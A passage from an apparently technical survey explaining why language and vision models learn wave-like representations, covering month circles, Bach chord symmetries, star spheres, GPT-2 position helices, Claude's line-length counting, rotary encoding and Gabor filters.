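The first pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when we centre the vectors by subtracting their average. The last has eigenvalue 0 and contributes nothing. The two in the middle are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. When each is scaled to length 1, they put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

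The same thing happens for any number of words around a cycle. If each entry depends only on the distance between two words, every row of the matrix is the row above moved along by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Let C(d) be the entry for words d steps apart, and apply the matrix to a wave of frequency k over N words:

$$\sum_d C(d)\,e^{2\pi ik(j+d)/N}=\Big(\sum_d C(d)\,e^{2\pi ikd/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi ikj/N}$$

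The wave is only multiplied by the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector. That factor is its eigenvalue and equals the Fourier transform of C. The sine and cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue, so together they make a circle rather than an ellipse.

### Months, years and ripples

In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. For an exponential fall, the radius of the nth circle is proportional to

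$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n$$

where the whole cycle has length 2 and σ is the distance over which the association falls to 37 per cent. (The formula is exact when the words are very closely spaced.) If σ were three months, for example, the second circle would be a little under 60 per cent as wide as the first, and the third about 40 per cent. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a plain circle. Adding the third direction brings in a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle.

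Years don't wrap around, so their matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately for an exponential fall. The eigenvectors are still waves and the formula for $a_n$ still holds, but the waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range of years. The first wave completes between 0.5 and 1 cycle, and the second between 1 and 1.5. Plotted against each other, these two trace an open loop that is easy to mistake for a circle. The weaker, faster waves add ripples to the loop.

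Plotting any two of these waves against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in Wikipedia word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, and also for the 365 calendar dates when they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years do not follow the general pattern.

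A probe can read the year from such waves because a sloping straight line is a sum of sine waves, and every extra wave improves the approximation. For a probe that uses the r strongest directions, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error, as a share of the total variance, is at most about 1.2/(r − 1), or 6 per cent for 21 directions. For places on a map, which have two coordinates, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√r. The proof assumes a coordinate that wraps around. They also tested the predicted rate on the years 1900 to 2020, which do not wrap around, and the error on the years used for fitting fell at that rate. On other years, the error rose sharply when r reached 60, the number of years used for fitting, unless they penalised large probe weights.

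PCA can produce sine waves from data with no oscillations in them, because the data are noisy or change smoothly over time. Shinn described these "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience, as summarised in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warned more generally that the patterns PCA finds can mislead intuition. Karkada and colleagues' waves for years follow the same pattern, so they may show only that neighbouring years have similar vectors. Smoothness does not explain a network like the one trained on addition mod 113, which used five scattered frequencies and did not use the slowest ones.

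### Tests on embeddings and language models

The match with Wikipedia word embeddings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Karkada and colleagues computed these embeddings directly instead of training them step by step. They counted word pairs in 2.72 billion tokens, built the matrix for the 25,000 most common words, and computed its eigenvectors. The comparison therefore tests whether real text is symmetric enough for the formulas to work, but it assumes that embeddings follow the matrix.

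Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, is a more independent test because its vectors were not computed from this matrix. Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of exponential decay from Wikipedia and compared the resulting shapes with the model's internal vectors for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed the predicted circle and the years the predicted open loop. Years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar vectors because the model processes years digit by digit, which the theory leaves out.

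For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that association weakens as distance on the map grows, and they computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states don't lie on a regular grid. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the country, and similar ones appeared in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors. This comparison is looser because the researchers chose the strength and range of the association by eye, although they say the patterns barely depend on either. They also left out Gemma 2 2B's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

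The theory usually predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly, but not their absolute size. One reason is that the simple version assumes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove that the waves still appear under a weaker assumption, but predicting their absolute size then requires the statistics of the whole vocabulary.

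### Removing every pair of months

The months form a circle even without the information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every month-month entry of the matrix to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving aside "May", which is also a verb), and their similarities were close to the original ones.

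The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year $t_i$ and letting its frequency vary with the season t:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

Here g is highest at zero and decreases on both sides. Averaged over the year, the association between any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between the times of year when each is most common. The matrix for all N seasonal words is therefore circulant too, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the eigenvectors, because hundreds of other words also contribute to them.

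The embeddings have only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix, one of which is the yearly wave. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce every entry, including the artificial zeros.

A small experiment supports this account. When the matrix contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with no month-month entries, the months came out in the right order, but they did not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The error fell as the researchers added more non-month words, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

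This resembles a known property of word analogies. Embeddings can still complete "king is to queen as man is to woman" after researchers delete every sentence that contains both words of a pair. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives such analogies from the same kind of matrix, but for words that differ in yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or plurality, rather than in their position on a scale.

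### Bach's chords

A cycle is only one kind of symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove a version of the result for any group. Suppose that each word corresponds to one element g of a finite group, and that applying the same operation to two words never changes their association. The coordinates of the word's vector are then

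$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,d}{n}}\;\rho(g)_{as}$$

where ρ is an irreducible representation of the group, d the size of its matrices, n the number of words and λ an eigenvalue that depends on the text. The indices a and s pick out one entry of the matrix. For the months, these entries are the familiar waves. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average association at each interval explained 87 per cent of the variation between individual pairs of months. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction), compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

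The new case is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves a chord up or down the twelve-note scale, and inversion mirrors its intervals, turning major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Combining them gives a group of 24 operations with the same structure as the rotations and flips of a regular twelve-sided polygon. Simple waves are not enough here because the order in which operations are applied matters.

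Storan and colleagues treated Bach's 371 chorales as a text of about 24,000 chords and counted which chords occurred within three places of each other. If the resulting matrix were perfectly symmetric under transposition and inversion, 19 numbers would describe it, instead of the 300 needed without these symmetries. Those 19 numbers explained 82.2 per cent of the variance in the matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well. Transposition symmetry alone, which allows 26 numbers, explained 83.0 per cent, so requiring inversion symmetry as well lowered the figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

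The theory predicts that in each important plane, the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size, rotated by some angle. In the strongest plane, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80.

The strongest plane contains the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show which keys are closely related. This circle has frequency 5 on a twelve-hour clock, so each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it ends up only 30 degrees from where it started. Storan and colleagues say they derive this circle, which other researchers had already found in chord embeddings from about 89,000 popular songs. The symmetry alone allows circles of five different frequencies, but Bach's chord sequences determine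 which is strongest.

### Stars on a sphere

The night sky also has a symmetry if the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had already found that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. They gave seven open models 25 prompts, such as "on star maps X lies beside", for each of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. No prompt mentioned coordinates. They then predicted each object's position in the sky using a linear map from the eight strongest directions of the model's vectors, fitted to the other 187 objects.

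In six of the seven models, the best layers explained up to 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in position, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map is coarse but recognisable. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose vectors hardly showed the sphere even though the model placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree when asked for coordinates.

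Berdnikov and Liokumovich also considered whether the models might store a flat star chart. A flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring stars on either side of the cut at opposite edges. The distances between the models' vectors showed no such cut. The researchers left open whether word statistics could explain the sphere.

Storan and colleagues' theory covers this case. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of sine waves. There are three of degree 1, which are just the three coordinates of a point on a globe, five of degree 2, seven of degree 3, and so on, with finer patterns at each degree. If C(t) is the association between two objects whose angle has cosine t, the strength of degree ℓ is

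$$c_\ell=\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt$$

where $P_\ell$ is a standard polynomial, with $P_1(t)=t$. A plain globe, with degree 1 only, would require the association to be proportional to t, apart from a constant. If it changes with angle in any other way, higher degrees have to appear as well.

Storan and colleagues looked for them in the published vectors from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At layer 72, the first four directions were mostly degree 1, the next four were degree 2, and then degree 3 began. The theory predicts three directions of degree 1 and five of degree 2. The extra direction in the first group comes largely from a difference between stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had noticed. Five of the seven models showed a similar order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b was again the exception.

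The symmetry is approximate. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained 49 per cent of the variation in the similarity of their vectors.

To connect the sphere to text, the researchers searched 24 old astronomy books and selected the four in which objects close together in the sky were significantly more likely to be mentioned together. These four books contained about 131,000 tokens. Their embeddings placed 39 objects roughly on the celestial sphere, with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. Degree 2 was barely detectable. In simulations, matching the language model required 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind. The model's training data could easily have included that much text about stargazing.

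The researchers weakened this evidence by picking the books for almost the same property that they then found in the embeddings. The evidence still shows that some ordinary prose contains enough information to build the sphere, though most prose does not. In the much larger Wikipedia sample, the correlation between association and closeness in the sky was only 0.01.

### Forecasts and fits

The high similarity scores combine predictions from symmetry with quantities that Storan and colleagues took from the data:

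| Case | Follows from the symmetry | Measured | Fitted or selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in Wikipedia | Circles with steps of 30°, 60° and so on | Size of each circle, from the text | A rotation or reflection in each plane |
| Chords in Bach | Paired circles of equal size | Strongest frequency, sizes and angle between the pair, from the chorales | A rotation or reflection in each plane |
| Stars in Mistral Large 2 | Blocks of 3, 5 and 7 directions | Similarity at each angle, from the model | Layer, best-matching directions, rotation and scale |
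| Stars in books | The same blocks | Association at each angle, from the books | The books and a rotation |

The researchers repeated the fitting on the shuffled data and got much lower scores, so the fitting alone does not explain the matches. But the similarities for Mistral Large 2 came from the model's own vectors, so that result is not a prediction from text. The same is true of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. It also had the paired circles, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, in a layer the researchers chose because it showed the pattern clearly.

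The strongest forecasts predict one set of data from another. Karkada and colleagues measured decay rates in Wikipedia and compared the resulting curves with Gemma 2 2B. Storan and colleagues estimated associations in one half of the chorales and predicted the embeddings of the other half. With the full symmetry imposed, 12 chorales were enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.892, compared with about 50 without any symmetry.

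Both groups also explained shapes researchers had already seen, including the circle of months and the sphere of stars. It is more impressive that the theory pointed to the higher spherical harmonics and the rate at which decoding error falls before anyone had reported them.

### Words without a symmetry

Most groups of words have no obvious symmetry, so the theory doesn't predict waves for them. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to categories such as organism, animal and bird, where association falls with distance on a family tree. The eigenvectors then split the categories along the branches of the tree. In one example, the second eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word embeddings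 and in Gemma 2B. Word statistics can therefore produce many shapes, and circles appear only where the words have a cyclic pattern of use.

The theorems also apply only to embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model's vector for a word depends on the context. In the Wikipedia sample, "may" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as other months, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues filtered these uses out, which raised the similarity for months from 0.90 to 0.96. A language model can use context to separate the month from the verb. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, its vector stayed out of place on the circle through all the layers, but when "The month of the year is" came before the word, the distortion faded from layer to layer.

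Context matters even more for the stars. With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere almost vanished from the eight strongest directions. A fixed table of word associations can't explain why the sphere appears for one question and fades for another, or why gpt-oss-120b has so little of it. It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for, because those that reason before answering can give most stars' coordinates to within one degree, far more precisely than anyone has read them from the sphere.

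## Position in text: learned position codes and character counting

Language models often represent position in a text with waves, even though position doesn't wrap around as months and remainders do. Vaswani and colleagues' transformer used sine and cosine waves computed from a formula. GPT-2 and BERT instead started with a table of random vectors, one per position, and training adjusted the entries like any other weights, so any waves in those tables were learned.

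### Tables of position vectors

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, examined the tables of three models. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. The researchers fitted a linear map from each vector to its position, and a classifier that had to decide which of two positions came later. They used 512 positions and tested on positions left out of the fitting:

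| Position vectors | Average error in position | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sine and cosine formula | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128, so even BERT's table contains some information about position. But each of BERT's vectors mainly resembles those of nearby positions, with no clear pattern further away. In GPT-2, the similarity between two vectors rises and falls repeatedly as their positions get further apart, as it does in the designed code.

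Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted the positional embedding matrix of GPT-2-small, which has 1,024 vectors of 768 values each. Three directions explained 90 per cent of the variance, and the positions formed a helix when plotted along them. Eight of nine GPT-2 models had a clear helix, and the ninth, GPT-2-XL, had a vaguer one. Five of the nine were retrained versions from Stanford, whose helices were shakier and had more loops than those of OpenAI's originals. Retraining therefore produced the same shape with a different frequency, much as networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies after different random starts.

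Wang and Chen compared the full vectors without PCA and found that their similarity fades with distance and then recovers. If the vectors only drifted smoothly apart, their similarity would not recover. The waves therefore can't come entirely from PCA, which can produce waves from data that merely vary smoothly, as the previous section explained.

Layer normalisation, a step in each layer that rescales vectors to a standard size, is a likely obstacle to coding position along a straight line, which would seem simpler. If position 500 and position 1,000 differed only in the length of their vectors, rescaling would remove much of the difference. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggested that this stability limits the effects of normalisation. A long path through vectors of nearly equal length has to bend.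 Readers of Yedidia's post proposed that a helix also lets a model look a fixed number of tokens back by applying the same rotation at every position. A straight line allows such a shift too, so this advantage alone does not explain the bend.

The designed code has the same property. If $\omega_i$ is the angle that pair i turns per position, the match between the codes for positions s and t is

$$PE_s\cdot PE_t=\sum_i\cos\omega_i(s-t)$$

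The dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors depends only on the distance between the positions, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes. But the sinusoidal formula gives every wave equal strength, from those that repeat every six tokens to those too slow to complete a cycle within GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. With vectors of 768 values, about 45 per cent of the waves would be that slow. GPT-2's learned position vectors have most of their variance in three directions, and OpenAI's versions of the model space out the first few positions more than the rest, which a fixed set of equally strong waves would not do.

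GPT-2-small hardly needs the fine detail of its position table. Replacing the vectors in each group of ten neighbouring positions with their average leaves the model's output almost unchanged, and performance only starts to break down with groups of 50 or 100. The model also gets information about order from the fact that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Its first layers use this to build a second, different helix. Averaging that helix in groups of ten badly disrupts the early attention heads that attend to the previous token, so the model seems to compute mainly with this helix rather than the one in the table.

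Neither a model's design nor its task guarantees a periodic position table. Wang and Chen attribute the difference between BERT and GPT-2 to the task, because a model given the text on both sides of a gap can usually fill it from nearby words. But the OPT models also have learned position tables and predict the next word, and while the version with 350 million parameters has GPT-2's pattern, the 125-million version and the larger ones don't. Among the Galactica models, which were trained on academic papers, the smaller ones have periodic tables, while in the largest the similarity between positions mostly just falls with distance. Nobody has identified what determines whether a table becomes periodic.

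### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied position counted in characters from the start of a line, which no table or formula supplies to the model. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. Its input includes none of these numbers, because each token is an arbitrary symbol that may stand for one character or a dozen.

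Researchers at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95 per cent of its variance. Despite the curve, a linear probe could read the count from the vectors almost perfectly after the second layer (R² = 0.985). Separately, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that each respond to a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, much as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to particular places. The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the model represents long lines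 less precisely.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first deleted its six directions in an early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. They then changed the count in a single example, where the line was 42 characters long and the limit was 50. The next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten more characters, and the model correctly predicted a line break. They subtracted the average vector for 42 within the six directions and added the average for another count, and this was enough to change the prediction.

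### Why the curve has ripples

Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would keep them perfectly distinct, but it would use up a large share of the model's directions. With a single direction, neighbouring counts would either be too close to tell apart or require very long vectors for the highest counts. Six dimensions are a compromise, and the ripples help keep the counts distinct within them.

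In a simplified version, suppose the 150 counts lie around a circle. Compare a code that consists of a constant and one slow wave with a code that also has a wave of twice the frequency, giving every dimension equal weight. The table shows how similar two counts are in each code:

| Characters apart | Slow wave only | With the faster wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
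| 30 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 60 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 75 | −0.33 | 0.20 |

The faster wave changes more from one count to the next, so similarity falls off sooner and nearby counts are easier to separate. But the faster wave also repeats, so the similarity dips below zero and then rises again, a pattern engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in Claude's average vectors, the features and the probes. The later rise does little harm because attention favours the highest score so strongly that a weak false match has little effect.

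The theory in the previous section predicts the same pattern if every count should resemble its neighbours to the same degree, and no other counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, and dropping the fast waves produces the ringing. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, although the simulation had no waves built into it.

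For Claude's actual curve, a given number of Fourier waves explained at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of PCA directions, which explain the most variance possible. The fit isn't exact, partly because ordinary waves do not get wider as the character count grows.

### Rotating one curve against another

At the end of each line, Claude stores the line's width on a second curve. The model uses attention to compare the two curves and determine how close the current line is to its limit. An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key. It takes information mostly from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

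With one-dimensional codes, the dot product would just multiply the count by the width. A count of 42 would score 2,100 against a width of 50 and 3,360 against a width of 80, so the score would say nothing about the approaching edge. Rotating a curve solves the problem. If both codes consist of the same waves, and the head turns the count forward by ε characters, the score for count i and width k is

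$$\sum_m a_m\cos w_m(i+\varepsilon-k)$$

where $w_m$ is the angle per character of wave m and $a_m$ its strength. The score peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line. It has the same form as the sum of waves in a + b − c that the mod-113 network used to pick its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights do this. When they multiplied the probe directions for count and width by one head's weights, each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not produce this alignment. This is better evidence of a Fourier code than the ripples are. Many curves have ripples, including the ones in the simulation, but a linear map can't in general slide a rippled curve along itself. It can do so for a curve made of waves, because it only has to rotate each circle.

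One head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Three heads in the same layer use different offsets, and each is most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that spaces the numbers of remaining characters evenly. The researchers say that after finding the first head, they correctly predicted that there had to be others, because one head could not produce the curvature. Removing the two dimensions again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Substituting a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

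Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, both with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, so this last step needs no wave-like representation. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arose because the model had predicted a different next word from the one in the text.

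### How the count comes about

The embeddings already contain each token's length, again on a rippled curve. Five attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running total. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head in effect multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter.

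The output of each of these heads lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are summed. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Including six more heads from the first two layers, which refine the estimate, raises the R² to 0.97.

This account suggested a way to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark a new starting point in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues put @@ into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered the probability of a break (originally 0.79) only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply, such as >> and }}, mostly come from code, and strings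 that drew more attention away from the line break tended to lower it more. The test is valuable because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and it could easily have failed.

They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, or how it handles words that span several tokens. Their detailed account also covers only one model. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, applied the same set-up to models with public weights. It found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, like those in Claude, and reported that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

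The waves come from the need to fit many distinct values into few dimensions and to compare them at a fixed offset. The task requires Claude to keep a count, but neither the task nor the text is periodic in the relevant sense, since a line of 100 characters is no more like a line of 50 than like one of 60. Claude seems to represent table rows and columns the same way it represents character counts. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ringing there, although they did not trace how the model uses it.

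### Rotary encoding: supplied waves, learned use

Models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 have no table of position vectors. They use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position, one pair of values at a time. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the resulting attention score for a query at position t and a key at position s as

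$$\sum_c \mu^q_c\,\mu^k_c\,\cos\big((s-t)\,\theta_c+\phi^k_c-\phi^q_c\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the length of a pair and $\phi$ is its angle before the rotation. The score is a sum of waves that vary with the distance between two tokens. Engineers fix the frequencies $\theta_c$, but the strengths and phases depend on weights that the model learns. A frequency has little effect on a head's score if the head keeps the corresponding pairs short.

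With 32 pairs and the base of 10,000 used in the original sine and cosine code, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn. The model can therefore use the fast pairs to pick out an exact distance. The slowest pair turns less than 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so the model can use it to compare the content of two tokens almost regardless of how far apart they are.

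Trained models use the slow pairs heavily. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that some heads concentrate on narrow bands of low frequencies, and argued that these heads mainly match meaning. One of them attends from a token to an apostrophe just before it, which also requires a little positional information. The paper also shows that such matching can't stay reliable over very long texts, because even a slow pair eventually rotates far enough to give a wrong token a high score.

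Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested the division of labour more directly and found that whether a head responded to the positions of tokens or to their identity corresponded closely to the frequencies it used, in every head examined. On artificial tasks that required only one of the two abilities, restricting the frequencies available to the heads controlled how well the model did. The link is therefore causal for those tasks, though not necessarily for ordinary text.

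The preference for slow waves emerges during training rather than being built into the design. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) measured the squared strength of each wave in the attention score and found that, after training, this strength is concentrated at low frequencies and the pattern is stable across prompts. The paper then varied the training data to control how far apart related tokens could be. When related tokens could be farther apart, the models used lower frequencies, following the inverse relationship the paper had predicted. Matching the period to the data is sensible because a wave that completes many cycles within the relevant distance gives the same score at several distances.

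The fixed design also has a drawback. In the formula above, the phases $\phi$ depend on the content of the tokens, so changing a word can shift the distance at which a head responds most. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built a variant in which content affects only the strengths. They tested both designs on finding a given letter in a string and then naming the letter a certain number of places to its left or right. Models with rotary encoding got 11 per cent right, and models with the variant got 95 per cent. The gain on ordinary web text was much smaller. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million parameters.

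*LeRoPE* (2026) kept rotary encoding but let training adjust its frequencies, which added only 32 parameters to each model. The adjusted models outperformed the standard ones at every size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, so the usual frequencies are not the best ones for text. The adjusted models still have to encode distance in waves, because the frequencies are the only part of the encoding that training can change.

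## Vision: wave-like filters in the first layers

Networks that process images also learn waves, but each wave usually covers only a small part of the picture. The first layer of a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, is a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. At every location, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter. After training on photographs, most first-layer filters are either blobs of contrasting colour or short runs of stripes known as Gabor filters.

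### A wave under a window

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window. The formula in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) amounts to

$$A\,e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}-\phi\right),\qquad u=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$$

x and y are a pixel's coordinates measured from the filter's centre, r is its distance from the centre, and A sets the filter's strength. The cosine is the wave, with wavelength λ in pixels, direction θ and phase φ. The exponential is the window, and σ sets its width. Without the window, the formula would describe a pure Fourier wave, whose stripes are equally strong across the whole image.

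One filter in the paper has a wavelength of 5.66 pixels and a σ of 2.2. At phase 0, it has a bright bar in the middle and a dark bar on each side, about 44 per cent as strong. The next bright bars have less than 4 per cent of the central strength, so the filter responds to a single thin line. Shifting the phase by a quarter of a cycle puts one bright bar beside one dark bar, which makes the filter respond to an edge. A Gabor filter specifies both frequency and location approximately. It lies between a pure wave, which has one exact frequency but covers every location, and a single pixel, which has an exact location but covers every frequency.

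### Sparse codes, independent components and labels

Neuroscientists already knew that many cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars at a particular place and angle. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a simple rule applied to natural images would produce such patterns. They described each patch I of 16 by 16 pixels as a weighted sum of 192 patterns $P_i$, and adjusted the patterns to minimise

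$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_iP_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second term, with a function such as S(a) = |a|, gives a smaller penalty for using a few patterns strongly than for using many weakly, which is why the method is called sparse coding. The patches came from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. Most of the patterns became small, oriented and tuned to a limited range of frequencies, like the cells. Three different choices of S gave similar results.

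In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) used a different rule, independent component analysis, which makes the filters' outputs as statistically independent as possible, so that one output reveals little about the others. They obtained 144 filters from 17,595 small image patches of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the filters were localized and oriented, and some were close to Gabor filters.

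Neither method used labels. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and nothing in its training explicitly rewarded sparse or independent outputs. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes how its first-layer filters still included blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reported that such filters were so common in networks trained on natural images that any others raised "suspicion of poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". Marchetti and colleagues list further training goals that produce these filters, including predicting what comes next. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes edge and blob detectors as the usual outcome, whatever the task.

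### Why the stripes stay short

Two pixels a given distance apart are about equally correlated wherever they lie in a photograph. The principal components of image patches should therefore be waves that run across the whole patch, by the same argument that put the months on a circle. Olshausen and Field found such waves, and they found identical-looking components in images that had the same strength at each frequency as the photographs but random phases. Randomising the phases destroys the edges, so principal components evidently carry no information about edges.

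A row of eight pixels that wraps around shows what sparse coding adds. Suppose that every image contains one edge, a bright pixel followed by a dark one, and that the edge is equally likely to be anywhere. The correlations depend only on distance, so the principal components are waves along the full row. The table compares two ways of describing an image, as a sum of these waves or as a sum of single edges. The cost is the sum of the absolute weights, with every pattern scaled to length 1:

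| Image | Waves needed | Cost | Edges needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge: 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 3.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Stripes: 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4 | 5.66 |

A sparse code represents single edges best with localized patterns and regular stripes best with full-width waves. Olshausen and Field confirmed this on artificial images. Their method recovered full-width gratings from images built from a few such gratings, and Gabor filters from images built from Gabor filters. The localized filters learned from photographs therefore depend on the localized edges in those photographs as well as on the sparseness requirement.

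Bell and Sejnowski make the same point in terms of correlations. Many different sets of filters produce uncorrelated outputs. One set consists of full-width waves, another has a small spot centred on each pixel, and the independent components lie in between. Correlations alone don't determine which set to use, so the choice has to depend on higher-order statistics, such as the alignment of many frequencies at an edge.

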